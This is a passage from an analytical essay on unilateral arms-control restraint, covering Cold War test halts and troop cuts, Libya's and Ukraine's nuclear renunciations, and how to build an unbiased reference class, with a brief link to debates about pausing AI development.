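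The initiator announces a series of conciliatory steps, carries them out and invites the rival to respond however it likes. Each step should be small enough to keep the initiator safe but too large for the rival to dismiss. If the rival responds, the initiator takes a bigger step next. If not, the initiator carries on for a while anyway, and pulls back only if the rival takes advantage. In theory, the rival will gradually stop seeing the initiator as an enemy and start to respond.

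Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, compared GRIT with two other strategies that begin with a unilateral step.

| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the initiator ask for a reply? | Yes, of any kind | Not openly | Yes, and it says which |
| What if no reply comes? | It takes more steps | It waits | It withdraws the step |
| Main aim | Less distrust | A habit of cooperation | A particular agreement |

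### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did the same. He also called for a test ban treaty. The Soviet Union did not test in the atmosphere either, and Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, a compromise he had long resisted. The treaty followed in August.

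The Soviet and American governments then froze their military budgets and cut production, or planned production, of nuclear material for bombs. The Soviet Union withdrew about 20,000 troops from East Germany, and the United States withdrew about 14,000 from West Germany.

The sequence looks like Osgood's strategy, GRIT. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book and that the approach worked. But Kennedy specified the reply he wanted, so George Bunn (Matthew's father) and Holloway classify the test halt as conditional reciprocity and only the tone of the speech as GRIT.

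In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the administration had slowed down because its gestures were succeeding too well. Western hopes for further agreements were high, West Germany was objecting more bitterly, and an election was approaching. Matthew Bunn replies that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under President Lyndon Johnson. Bunn's father and Holloway think the cooperation ended later, after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and the escalation of the war in Vietnam.

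A more serious objection is that both governments already wanted the treaty. Cameron draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argues that Moscow worried most about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. A ban on atmospheric tests would make such weapons much harder to develop. Kennedy's officials and the Soviets also reached an unwritten understanding that Moscow would leave West Berlin alone and West Germany would stay non-nuclear.

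Kennedy also gave up little by halting atmospheric tests. The last American series had ended seven months earlier, and he could still test underground. An insincere president could easily have made the same offer, a complaint Eisenhower had made about Khrushchev's halt in 1958.

Shared interests do not fully explain the timing, however. The United States had first proposed a partial ban in 1959, when the Soviet Union also had reasons to fear a nuclear West Germany. By the summer of 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had taken place and Kennedy had changed his approach. His speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to accept an old offer. The episode counts as matched, with some doubt about how much Kennedy's restraint contributed.

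### Gorbachev's test halt of 1985

On 28 July 1985 Gorbachev, who had taken office that March, wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the halt several times, and it lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

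Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, examined why Washington dismissed the halt as propaganda:

- Gorbachev made it public only a day after telling Reagan. Jack Matlock, who later became ambassador to Moscow, called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected".
- Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just beforehand. Reagan told reporters that it had finished its tests and that a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up.
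- Matlock recalled that many officials remembered how Khrushchev had ended the earlier moratorium and were determined not to be fooled again.
- Some suspected that the real target was Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences against missiles. A Soviet paper prepared for the Reykjavik summit of 1986 does discuss how test limits could hold back American space weapons, so the suspicion had some basis.

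Reagan would probably have refused to join the Soviet testing halt even if he had known it was sincere. He had begun a large nuclear modernisation programme in 1981, and he concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.

Reagan made a counter-offer to Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. Tass dismissed it as a distraction. The two countries' specialists held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and each side visited the other's test site in January 1988, two and a half years after Gorbachev first announced the moratorium. Two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions came into force in December 1990.

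The political scientist Alan Collins credits Gorbachev's persistence with starting to break down Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found that the test halt improved the Soviet image among the American public, American allies and a few Reagan officials. Gorbachev was offering many other things at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the halt contributed. It should be labelled "ignored" and "disbelieved" while it lasted, and also "reversed" from February 1987. It is not a matched case, although writers who judge it by the improved relations of 1988 could easily count it as one.

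Gorbachev had more success with a different halt, on anti-satellite weapons, because Congress responded when the president would not. In 1983 Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, promised that his country would not be the first to put such weapons into space. Gorbachev continued the halt and asked the United States to join, but the Reagan administration tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985. In 1986 Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained, and kept some version of that restriction until 1995. A historian who looked only at the White House would record the Soviet halt as ignored.

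### The troop cuts of December 1988

Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration, including Dulles in 1956, attributed the cuts to propaganda and economic need and offered nothing in return. Khrushchev meanwhile boasted about his missiles and told the West that communism would bury it. In 1961, after Kennedy expanded American forces during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before.

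For years, Khrushchev took large and fairly visible steps, as Osgood's GRIT strategy recommends, but the American view of him hardly changed. This is some evidence against GRIT, though his threats may explain the failure, since Osgood wanted the initiator's conduct as a whole to reduce tension.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men within two years, without waiting for negotiations. The plan included withdrawing six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disbanding them. Soviet forces in those countries would shrink by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. These withdrawals went further than any proposal NATO had made in 14 years of failed talks on conventional forces.

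Washington took Gorbachev's promise seriously but waited to see whether he would keep it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if the Soviet Union made the cuts, the threat of a surprise attack on Western Europe would practically disappear. Gorbachev made the announcement between George H. W. Bush's election and inauguration, when a warm relationship with the new administration was not certain.

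Other Warsaw Pact countries then announced cuts of their own, and the alliance published military data that NATO had wanted for years. The Warsaw Pact also agreed to give up its lead in tanks and artillery, which required much larger cuts from it than from NATO. In May 1989, five months after the speech, NATO offered to negotiate limits on combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had refused before. NATO also dropped plans for a new short-range nuclear missile in Germany. In July 1990 it declared nuclear weapons a last resort, and that November the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

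Bidgood and Revill find signs of a new spirit between the two governments only in late 1990, about two years after the speech. By then the Berlin Wall had opened, several communist governments had fallen, and Moscow had joined Washington in calling for an arms embargo on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait. The Soviet cuts probably started the change in relations, but these later events did much to confirm it.

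Soviet commanders thought NATO had given too little in return, and complained especially that the United States would not discuss its navy, where it was furthest ahead. Many people who shared their view of Gorbachev's policy supported the attempted coup of August 1991. The episode therefore counts as partly matched, and Gorbachev's restraint did him serious political harm at home.

### The presidential initiatives of 1991

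The coup against Gorbachev failed within days, but it left American leaders worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Bush responded on 27 September 1991 by announcing cuts to American nuclear forces and challenging the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts on 5 October.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate them all | Eliminate artillery shells, missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads centrally and eliminate some |
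| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines | The same |
| Bombers | Take them off alert | The same |
| Long-range missiles | Take those due for removal under the START treaty off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missiles and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
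| Extra steps | Offer talks on missiles with several warheads | Stop nuclear tests for a year; cut below the START limits |

Bush planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others in the United States, and Bunn and Holloway put the expected Soviet withdrawals at more than 10,000. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical (short-range) weapons out of service. Koch (2018) reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994.

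Both leaders had reasons to cut weapons regardless of what the other did. Bush wanted to save money and was prepared to go ahead without a Soviet response. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles during a deepening economic crisis. The Soviet Union had already begun withdrawing weapons from its non-Russian republics before Bush spoke. Still, Baglione (1997) argues in *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions* that neither Soviet decline nor domestic politics alone is enough to explain the cuts.

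In this case too, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior Soviet political and military officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and that others had to talk them into a positive reply. Gorbachev appears not to have shared their doubts, so whether a historian counts the offer as believed depends on whose opinion the historian records.

The two sides never agreed on a way to check the withdrawals, and neither president made a legal commitment. NTI concludes that compliance is difficult to establish. In a passage quoted by NIPP (2021), an American think tank, the American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among commitments that Russia was "either rejecting or avoiding". Both the government and the think tank had an interest in presenting Russia as unreliable, and the quoted passage gives no figures for Russian weapons. But without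 an agreed way to check, their complaint is hard to prove or refute. Russia matched the American withdrawals in the 1990s, but nobody outside Russia can say how completely.

Gorbachev's one-year halt to nuclear testing in 1991 is an unusually close comparison with 1985, when he made almost the same promise but the United States did not match it. The 1991 halt prompted members of both American parties to propose one in Congress, and Bush signed the resulting law in October 1992. Bidgood and Revill report that the United States has not resumed testing since. Gorbachev had much more credibility in 1991, but the American nuclear build-up was also largely complete, so Congress was asking the Pentagon to give up less.

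### What systematic studies found

Goldstein and Freeman tested strategies like Osgood's GRIT statistically in *Three-Way Street* (1990). They measured how the United States, the Soviet Union and China responded to one another's cooperative and hostile acts during the Cold War, using records drawn largely from press reports. According to Bunn and Holloway, studies of this kind found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat. A single friendly act with no request for a reply usually did not overcome bureaucratic inertia in the other government.

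Records like these miss secret conduct, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme.

In *U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1988), William Rose used case studies to examine conditions that earlier theory suggested might favour a Soviet response, such as bargaining style, the costs and benefits to Moscow, and politics inside and outside the Soviet Union. One of his subjects was missile defence. In 1967 Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under pressure to build defences because Moscow was building them, and proposed that both hold back. The Soviet Union agreed to talks in 1968, and American satellites showed that work had stopped at a site near Moscow that was two-thirds complete. A treaty followed in 1972.

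Researchers' choice of cases affected their conclusions. Between 1966 and 1979 the United States did not increase its number of long-range missiles. Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass counted this as an initiative and concluded in 1987 that the Soviet Union did not respond to restraint in offensive weapons. Rose left this case out, as did Bunn and Holloway, who point out that the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile and had not invited a Soviet response. Omitting it is the better choice, because a country that is adding warheads is not showing restraint.

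Bunn and Holloway's own list of nine important attempts up to 1991 leaves out failures. Only one attempt on it, Khrushchev's troop cuts, drew no response at all. The list omits the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and Gorbachev's test halt of 1985, and Bunn and Holloway mention the neutron bomb only in passing. Including these three failures lowers the share that drew some response from eight of nine (89%) to eight of twelve (67%). The list also counts the removal of missiles from Cuba and Turkey, which was a secret bargain and not unilateral restraint. Excluding it lowers the share to seven of eleven (64%).

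Even a complete list of unilateral steps might make the strategy look more effective than it is. George Downs and David Rocke found that leaders hesitate to act first when they are unsure how the rival will respond. If leaders mostly act when they expect a favourable reply, the steps they took will have drawn more replies than the steps they rejected would have.

Bunn and Holloway conclude that conditional reciprocity has the best record. Nearly all the matched steps between 1957 and 1972 took that form, and they believe secret talks preceded the successful steps of the 1960s. A leader who names a condition can answer critics at home, and one who has already sounded out the rival runs less risk. But prior talks also make these cases resemble ordinary negotiation, so the cases are weaker evidence about an actor who holds back without any understanding with its rival.

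Bidgood and Revill studied three cases, including a failure, but warn that three are too few to support general rules. They assess the impact of the American renunciation of biological weapons mainly through the treaty it helped to produce. That assessment omits the Soviet Union's secret expansion of its own biological weapons program, which violated the treaty.

### What the matched cases had in common

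Khrushchev kept cutting troops and Gorbachev kept renewing his test halt, but the other side matched neither, so persistence does not distinguish the matched cases from the failures. Neither does early private notice, which Bidgood and Revill recommend. Gorbachev told Reagan a day before his public announcement in 1985, while Bush told Moscow only hours ahead in 1991, according to Koch. Bush's envoy and his phone call to Gorbachev may have helped, but the two leaders also knew and trusted each other by then.

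Bidgood and Revill also suggest that unilateral steps work better once weapons development has levelled off. That idea fits most of the episodes.

| Episode | The rival's own weapons work at the time | Did the rival hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | The United States was about to begin a test series | No |
| Three-way test halt, November 1958 | All three had just hurried through their tests | Yes, until 1961 |
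| Kennedy's halt, 1963 | Large test series had ended in 1962 | Yes |
| Renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | The Soviet programme had stalled, but scientists wanted to revive it | No |
| Neutron bomb deferral, 1978 | The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20 | No |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | The United States was modernising its arsenal | No |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | NATO planned a new short-range missile for Germany | In part, and it dropped the missile |
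| Bush's initiative, 1991 | The Soviet build-up had ended | Yes |
| Soviet test halt, October 1991 | The American build-up had largely ended | Yes, within a year |

Biological weapons are the clearest exception, because new methods in genetics revived a Soviet programme that had stalled. The deciding factor is whether the rival expects to gain from its next step, and a pause in its work may be poor evidence either way when the science is moving fast.

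The pattern also rests on judgments made after the outcome was known, so an analyst could easily infer that a rival had finished building from the fact that it then stopped.

If the pattern is right, rivals match restraint most readily when they have least to lose by it, so a match may be weak evidence that the first step changed their minds. The Soviet reply of 1991 shows roughly how much Moscow was willing to give up. Gorbachev's advisers seriously considered scrapping every long-range nuclear bomber, which would have saved more money, but the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who had come from the air force, rejected the idea.

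## Renunciations followed by attack: Libya and Ukraine

Libya ended its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil. Other governments believed them and gave them something in return, but years later, governments that had given them assurances attacked them. In the failures described so far, by contrast, a rival resumed testing, cheated, kept building or doubted the restraint.

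### What Libya gave up

Muammar Qaddafi took power in 1969 and began trying to get a nuclear bomb the following year. His officials tried to buy one from China, Pakistan and India, and later bought equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly argues that from 1998 Qaddafi kept the programme mainly because he thought the United States might punish him even if he gave it up. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, he feared that admitting to the programme would give the United States a justification for invading Libya too.

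American and British officials eased this fear in secret talks. In October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to Libya. They showed the Libyans their evidence in private, and Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam later said this discretion had reassured his father. Qaddafi hesitated again in December, when American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned Qaddafi to reassure him. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons.

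Libya had asked for a security guarantee and did not get one, according to the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. The United States did lift most of its sanctions, and it restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

By September 2004, everything Khan's network had supplied had left Libya. It amounted to much less than a bomb. According to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, Libya had received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type and parts for 200 more. It had ordered 10,000 of a newer type, but none of the rotating parts had arrived. Libya also had documents on how to design a nuclear weapon. The inspectors concluded that Libya could not design or make the weapon's components, although they could not reconstruct the whole programme.

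Saif al-Islam and the head of Libya's nuclear programme both told Braut-Hegghammer that the programme had been five years from the nuclear threshold, an estimate she calls clearly unrealistic. Libya therefore believed it was giving up the chance to build a bomb, but it may not have been able to build one, so this is a doubtful case of restraint.

Libya's renunciation of chemical weapons was incomplete. After Qaddafi fell, the new government found chemical weapons that he had never declared. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the stock of mustard agent and identified artillery shells as chemical munitions (OPCW, 2012).

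### The intervention of 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces fought back. On 17 March the United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American strikes began two days later. *Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya* (2011), from AFRICOM, the American military command for Africa, described the strikes as limited and intended to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. Rebels killed Qaddafi in October 2011. A committee of the British parliament later found that the limited mission had turned into an "opportunist policy of regime change", according to Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*.

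Pauly thinks Britain and the United States both broke the bargain of 2003. The case is stronger against Britain, which signed a letter in June 2006 promising not to use force against Libya's "territorial integrity or political independence". The United States put no such promise in writing. The Security Council had authorised the intervention, but that is a better defence of the first air strikes than of helping to overthrow the government.

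The bargain hardly came up in Washington. According to memoirs by several people who attended President Barack Obama's meetings on Libya, the senior advisers argued about massacres and democracy. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, and the discussion then moved on.

On 22 March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" and said the United States had used sweet words about security to get Libya to disarm, as quoted in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. The State Department rejected the claim the same day, according to *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings* (Hwang, 2011). North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and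 2009. The attack on Libya gave it a good argument for keeping them, but the statement does not show that it would otherwise have given them up.

Many Libyan officials regretted the deal well before the bombing. Those Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated because the economic gains were small and other countries treated them as second-class. Saif al-Islam told her that one of his father's hardest worries in 2003 was that Western powers might one day support a popular uprising against an unarmed Libya.

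### The warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, around 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, the third-largest stock in the world, according to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022). Strategic warheads are for long-range weapons, in this case intercontinental missiles and cruise missiles carried by bombers.

Control of the missiles was disputed. The General Staff in Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired them on its own in 1992. Ukraine's government claimed ownership as a successor to the Soviet state, had custody of the bases, and wanted the ability to block a launch from its territory.

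Ukraine's engineers had built long-range missiles for the Soviet Union, so they might eventually have worked around the launch codes or put the nuclear material into new warheads. But Ukraine had no plant for making warheads or their nuclear material, and Russian factories serviced the existing ones. Keeping a working arsenal would have taken years and a great deal of money, during an economic collapse and against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington.

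Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia, and the last left in 1996. In return it received fuel for its power stations, help with dismantling, and the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994.

### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

The memorandum has six short points, published in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994). Russia, Britain and the United States made these commitments to Ukraine:

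- to respect its independence, sovereignty and "existing borders";
- to refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the United Nations Charter;
- to refrain from economic coercion;
- to seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffered or faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear state;
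- to consult, along with Ukraine, if a question arose about these commitments.

None of the Budapest Memorandum's six points obliges anyone to defend Ukraine. The point about the Security Council applies only to nuclear aggression, and Russia can veto council action. In the points on borders, force and coercion, the United States, Britain and Russia "reaffirm" commitments they already had.

Part of the later argument over the memorandum comes from its title. The English text uses "assurances", while the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian texts use the word for "guarantees". The duties are the same in all three languages, but Ukrainians still often read the memorandum as a guarantee. The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024), for example, describes agreements that "would guarantee the country's sovereignty and independence".

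Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and sent troops and weapons into eastern Ukraine, then launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. This broke its commitments to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Britain and the United States disappointed Ukrainians by staying out of the fighting, but that did not break their own commitments.

### Whether anyone exploited the renunciations

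Four claims have to be true before "exploited" is the right label.

| Claim | Libya | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| The country gave up a usable weapon, or one it could soon have had | Doubtful: it had designs and parts but no working enrichment plant | Partly: it had warheads but could not launch them alone |
| The later attacker accepted the renunciation as real | Yes for nuclear weapons, though Libya hid some chemical ones | Yes: Russia itself received the warheads |
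| The weapon would have prevented the attack | Unlikely, since Libya would probably not have had one by 2011 | Uncertain |
| The attacker took advantage of the weapon's absence | Little sign of it in the American memoirs | Plausible, but the Russian records are closed |

Libya fails this test on present evidence. Its lack of nuclear weapons may have made the intervention easier, but the governments that attacked it were responding to an uprising and seem to have given little thought to the 2003 disarmament deal. The case against Russia is stronger, because Russia asked for Ukraine's warheads, received them and later invaded. But about eighteen years passed between the last shipment and the seizure of Crimea, and nobody outside the Kremlin can show how much Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons influenced Russia's decisions.

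Both cases fit better under "matched" and later "reversed", with the attacker as the party that reversed. In return for the renunciations, the stronger powers refrained from using force for years, then attacked. A coder who checked either case three or five years after the announcement would have found no attack.

### Whether keeping the weapons would have helped

*Nuclear lesson from Libya*, a 2011 opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, argued that Qaddafi should have kept his nuclear programme, and imagined a Libya able to destroy an American base in Italy. The Libyans estimated that they might have had a bomb by about 2009, but the inspectors' evidence indicates that they would not have come close. To continue, they would have had to keep buying parts from a network that the CIA had already penetrated, soon after the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned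 out not to have.

If Libya's nuclear program had succeeded, a bomb would not have stopped Libyans from rebelling, but it might well have kept foreign aircraft away. According to a comment quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2011, outsiders have to assume that a collapsing regime will threaten to use its nuclear weapons, and even a bluff would change their whole strategy.

Ukraine, unlike Libya, had nuclear warheads, so it is more plausible that keeping them would have prevented an attack, but several things would still have had to go right. If Ukraine had a 50% chance of gaining full control of a working arsenal, a 60% chance of then keeping it for decades despite sanctions and Russian threats, and a 70% chance of then deterring Russia in both 2014 and 2022, the combined chance would be 21%. These numbers are invented, and a 21% chance of avoiding such a war would still be worth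 a lot, but the example shows why it is too simple to say that Ukraine gave up its protection in 1994.

The war provides evidence both for and against nuclear deterrence. Russia's thousands of nuclear weapons did not stop Ukrainian troops from entering its Kursk region in August 2024, but NATO countries have kept their own forces out of the war, partly from fear of nuclear war. A Ukrainian arsenal would probably have been better at deterring the open invasion of 2022 than the seizure of Crimea, which began with soldiers in unmarked uniforms and met little resistance.

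### The penalty for renouncing

The penalty for renouncing a weapon is the extra harm a government suffers because it gave the weapon up. Nobody knows how large this penalty was for Libya or Ukraine, because measuring it requires the counterfactuals above. Other governments act on the penalty they expect, which can be much larger or smaller than the real one.

Suppose a government thinks it has a 5% chance of being invaded if it keeps its weapons programme and a 15% chance if it gives the programme up. If it would lose 100 units in an invasion, disarming raises its expected loss by 10. Sanctions relief worth 8 would not persuade it to disarm, even if every rival were certain to believe it had done so. If disarming raised the chance of invasion to only 10%, the expected loss would rise by 5 and the same offer would be enough.

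Libya and Ukraine are therefore evidence about whether governments will choose restraint. They are much weaker evidence about whether rivals will believe a government that does, because their rivals mostly did believe them, and the promises that proved unreliable came from the stronger side.

Fear of the penalty can still indirectly affect a rival's belief that a government is sincere. A government that gives up all its weapons exposes itself to attack, while one that keeps a secret stock does not, so the fear should discourage sincere governments more than insincere ones. In the earlier example of the closed weapons plant, if the fear halved the share of sincere governments that would close one and left the insincere share unchanged, the closure would raise the rival's belief from 0.30 to only 0.39, instead of 0.56.

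### Opinion since 2022

On 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum. He warned that if they failed, Ukraine would have the right to doubt the whole package of decisions made in 1994. Ukraine has not announced a nuclear weapons programme since.

Ukrainian public support for nuclear weapons has grown since 1994. In the middle of that year, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found 30% of Ukrainians in favour of owning nuclear weapons and 50% in favour of a nuclear-free Ukraine (Gwara Media, 2024). In December 2024, it found that 73% supported restoring the country's nuclear weapons and 20% opposed it (Ukrainska Pravda, *Two-thirds of Ukrainians support restoring country's nuclear arsenal*, 2024). The questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough.

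Rubryka's *Ukrainian citizens generally support return of nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that support for the return of nuclear weapons fell to 46%, with 44% against, when the institute asked people to assume that Ukraine would lose Western support and face sanctions. It rose to 58% when the question added that Ukraine had enough resources to hold out until the weapons were ready.

In a poll published in December 2025, the research agency Info Sapiens asked Ukrainians which security guarantee would be best. Ukraine's own nuclear weapons came first with 31.1%, and NATO membership fell to 19.4% from 29.3% a year earlier, according to *31% of Ukrainians consider creation of their own nuclear weapons*. The New Europe Center, the Kyiv think tank that commissioned the poll, attributed the result to disappointment with international support.

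## How to build a fairer reference class

Sceptics cite Libya and Ukraine because both were later attacked, and advocates of an AI pause cite Asilomar because it ended well. Merging the two lists would not produce a fair sample, because the share of failures would depend on how many of each group had contributed.

The cases described so far were chosen for their outcomes. The 1958 test moratorium is included because the Soviet Union broke it, and the American renunciation of biological weapons because the Soviet Union cheated. The cases illustrate how restraint can hold or fail, but a success rate calculated from them would mostly reflect how they were chosen.

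A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. To build a fair one, the forecaster has to decide which cases belong before looking at how they ended.

### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many classes, and each can give a different rate. An insurer who wants to know how likely a man of 60 is to reach 80 could look at all men of 60, at those who smoke, or at those who smoke and cycle to work. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) traces it to a 1949 book by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

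Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Men who smoke and cycle resemble the insurer's customer more closely than a broader class does, but the insurer may have records of only a dozen. Ideally, dividing the class further would not change the rate, but nobody can confirm this with finite data, because they would have to check every possible division.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects all the main accounts of probability, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief, although some philosophers think it affects only people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who has a hunch that a rival will match a pause 30% of the time still has to decide which past cases should inform the hunch.

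In the late 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people who forecast a project tend to reason from its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. They advised forecasters to choose a reference class, find out how its outcomes were distributed, and only then adjust for the details of the new case. The size of the adjustment should depend on how well such details have predicted outcomes in the past.

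### Which cases belong

A class for judging how rivals respond to restraint needs an inclusion rule that makes no reference to the result. Four conditions are enough:

1. The actor could have gone ahead.
2. The rival could see the restraint at the time.
3. The rival could have responded by holding back too.
4. The case enters on the day the actor announces the restraint, whatever follows.

Britain's nuclear tests show why the first condition matters. Britain last tested in November 1991, and by then it was using the American site in Nevada. When the United States stopped testing in 1992, British tests stopped as a result, according to The Independent's *The history of test ban treaties*. A list that counted this as British restraint would include a success that Britain did not choose.

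The second condition leaves out the weapons that governments quietly dropped, since no rival could react to them.

James Mahoney and Gary Goertz's *The Possibility Principle* (2004) provides a useful test for the third condition. It addresses which "negative" cases belong in a study of, say, revolutions. Nearly every country in nearly every year had no revolution, and a researcher learns very little about what causes one from Canada in 1890. The paper therefore recommends including a negative case only if the outcome was possible there. By this test, a rival's failure to match a halt is not a negative case if the rival had no programme to stop or had already stopped.

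Researchers could misapply a rule that includes only cases where the rival could have matched the restraint. Reagan would probably have refused to join Gorbachev's 1985 nuclear test halt even if he had trusted it, so someone might argue that a match was impossible and drop the case, which would exclude a failure because of its outcome. The rule should therefore use only facts from before the announcement, such as whether the rival was still testing.

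The principle is also limited here because, according to *Appendix F*, which covers methods for choosing negative cases, it suits research that sorts cases into types better than research about probabilities. It helps a researcher discard irrelevant failures, but someone still has to find all the relevant ones.

Under these conditions, the neutron bomb deferral would enter a class of signals about weapons in general, marked as a case with mixed motives.

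### How to code them

Coding means assigning each case to a category by a written rule. Five rules deal with the problems in the cases so far:

- Record conduct and belief in separate columns.
- Allow "unknown". A coder who has to choose between "matched" and "ignored" will sometimes guess, and the guesses may follow the coder's own theory.
- Fix the observation dates in advance. One year is a natural choice because several governments announced halts for a year, and five years gives the response time to break down.
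- Count a reply once. If one state stops and another answers by stopping, the answer is the outcome of the first halt and not a new success.
- Close the case when the actor resumes. Extending a halt does not open a new case, but a halt after a resumption does.

Ideally, two people would code every case without seeing each other's answers. Where they disagree, the rule is probably unclear.

### A survey of 44 attempts at arms control

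The largest set of coded cases that AI governance writers have compiled is in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), a CNAS study that compares the ban on blinding lasers with failed limits on submarines. It lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and gives a verdict on each. The wording of the verdicts varies, but they fall roughly into seven groups.

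| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful | 15 |
| Generally or largely successful | 9 |
| Successful, then collapsed or under threat | 3 |
| Mixed or partial | 4 |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 4 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 24 (59%) were at least generally successful. Yet Scharre and Lamberth also write that arms control among states is "the exception rather than the rule". The 59% excludes weapons that states never tried to limit, and most of the time states compete without trying to limit a weapon at all. If states had tried to limit one weapon in ten and 59% of the attempts had worked, they would have successfully limited about 6% of weapons.

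The survey includes many failures, which makes it much better evidence than a list of four precedents in a footnote. But its inclusion rule lets in some successes more easily than failures. Three of the 44 attempts involved no explicit agreement. German troops gave up the sawback bayonet in the First World War, and the superpowers refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Scharre and Lamberth count all three as successes, though they consider the anti-satellite norm under threat. Unspoken restraint that breaks down early may leave nothing to list. The Soviet halts to nuclear testing in 1958 and 1985 are missing because the survey's entry on nuclear tests covers only treaties.

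The survey's 44 attempts also overlap, so they are not 44 separate trials. Four regional treaties, such as the one that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, count towards the entries on both nuclear tests and nuclear-free zones. By contrast, five Soviet-American and Russian-American agreements on the number of nuclear weapons share one entry.

Whether a case counts as a success depends heavily on the question a reader wants to answer. Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1972 ban on biological weapons "generally successful, with some exceptions". That is reasonable if the question is how many states have biological weapons. But one exception was the Soviet Union, which secretly built the largest programme in the world. The ban therefore counts as a failure if a government wants to know whether its main rival will match its restraint.

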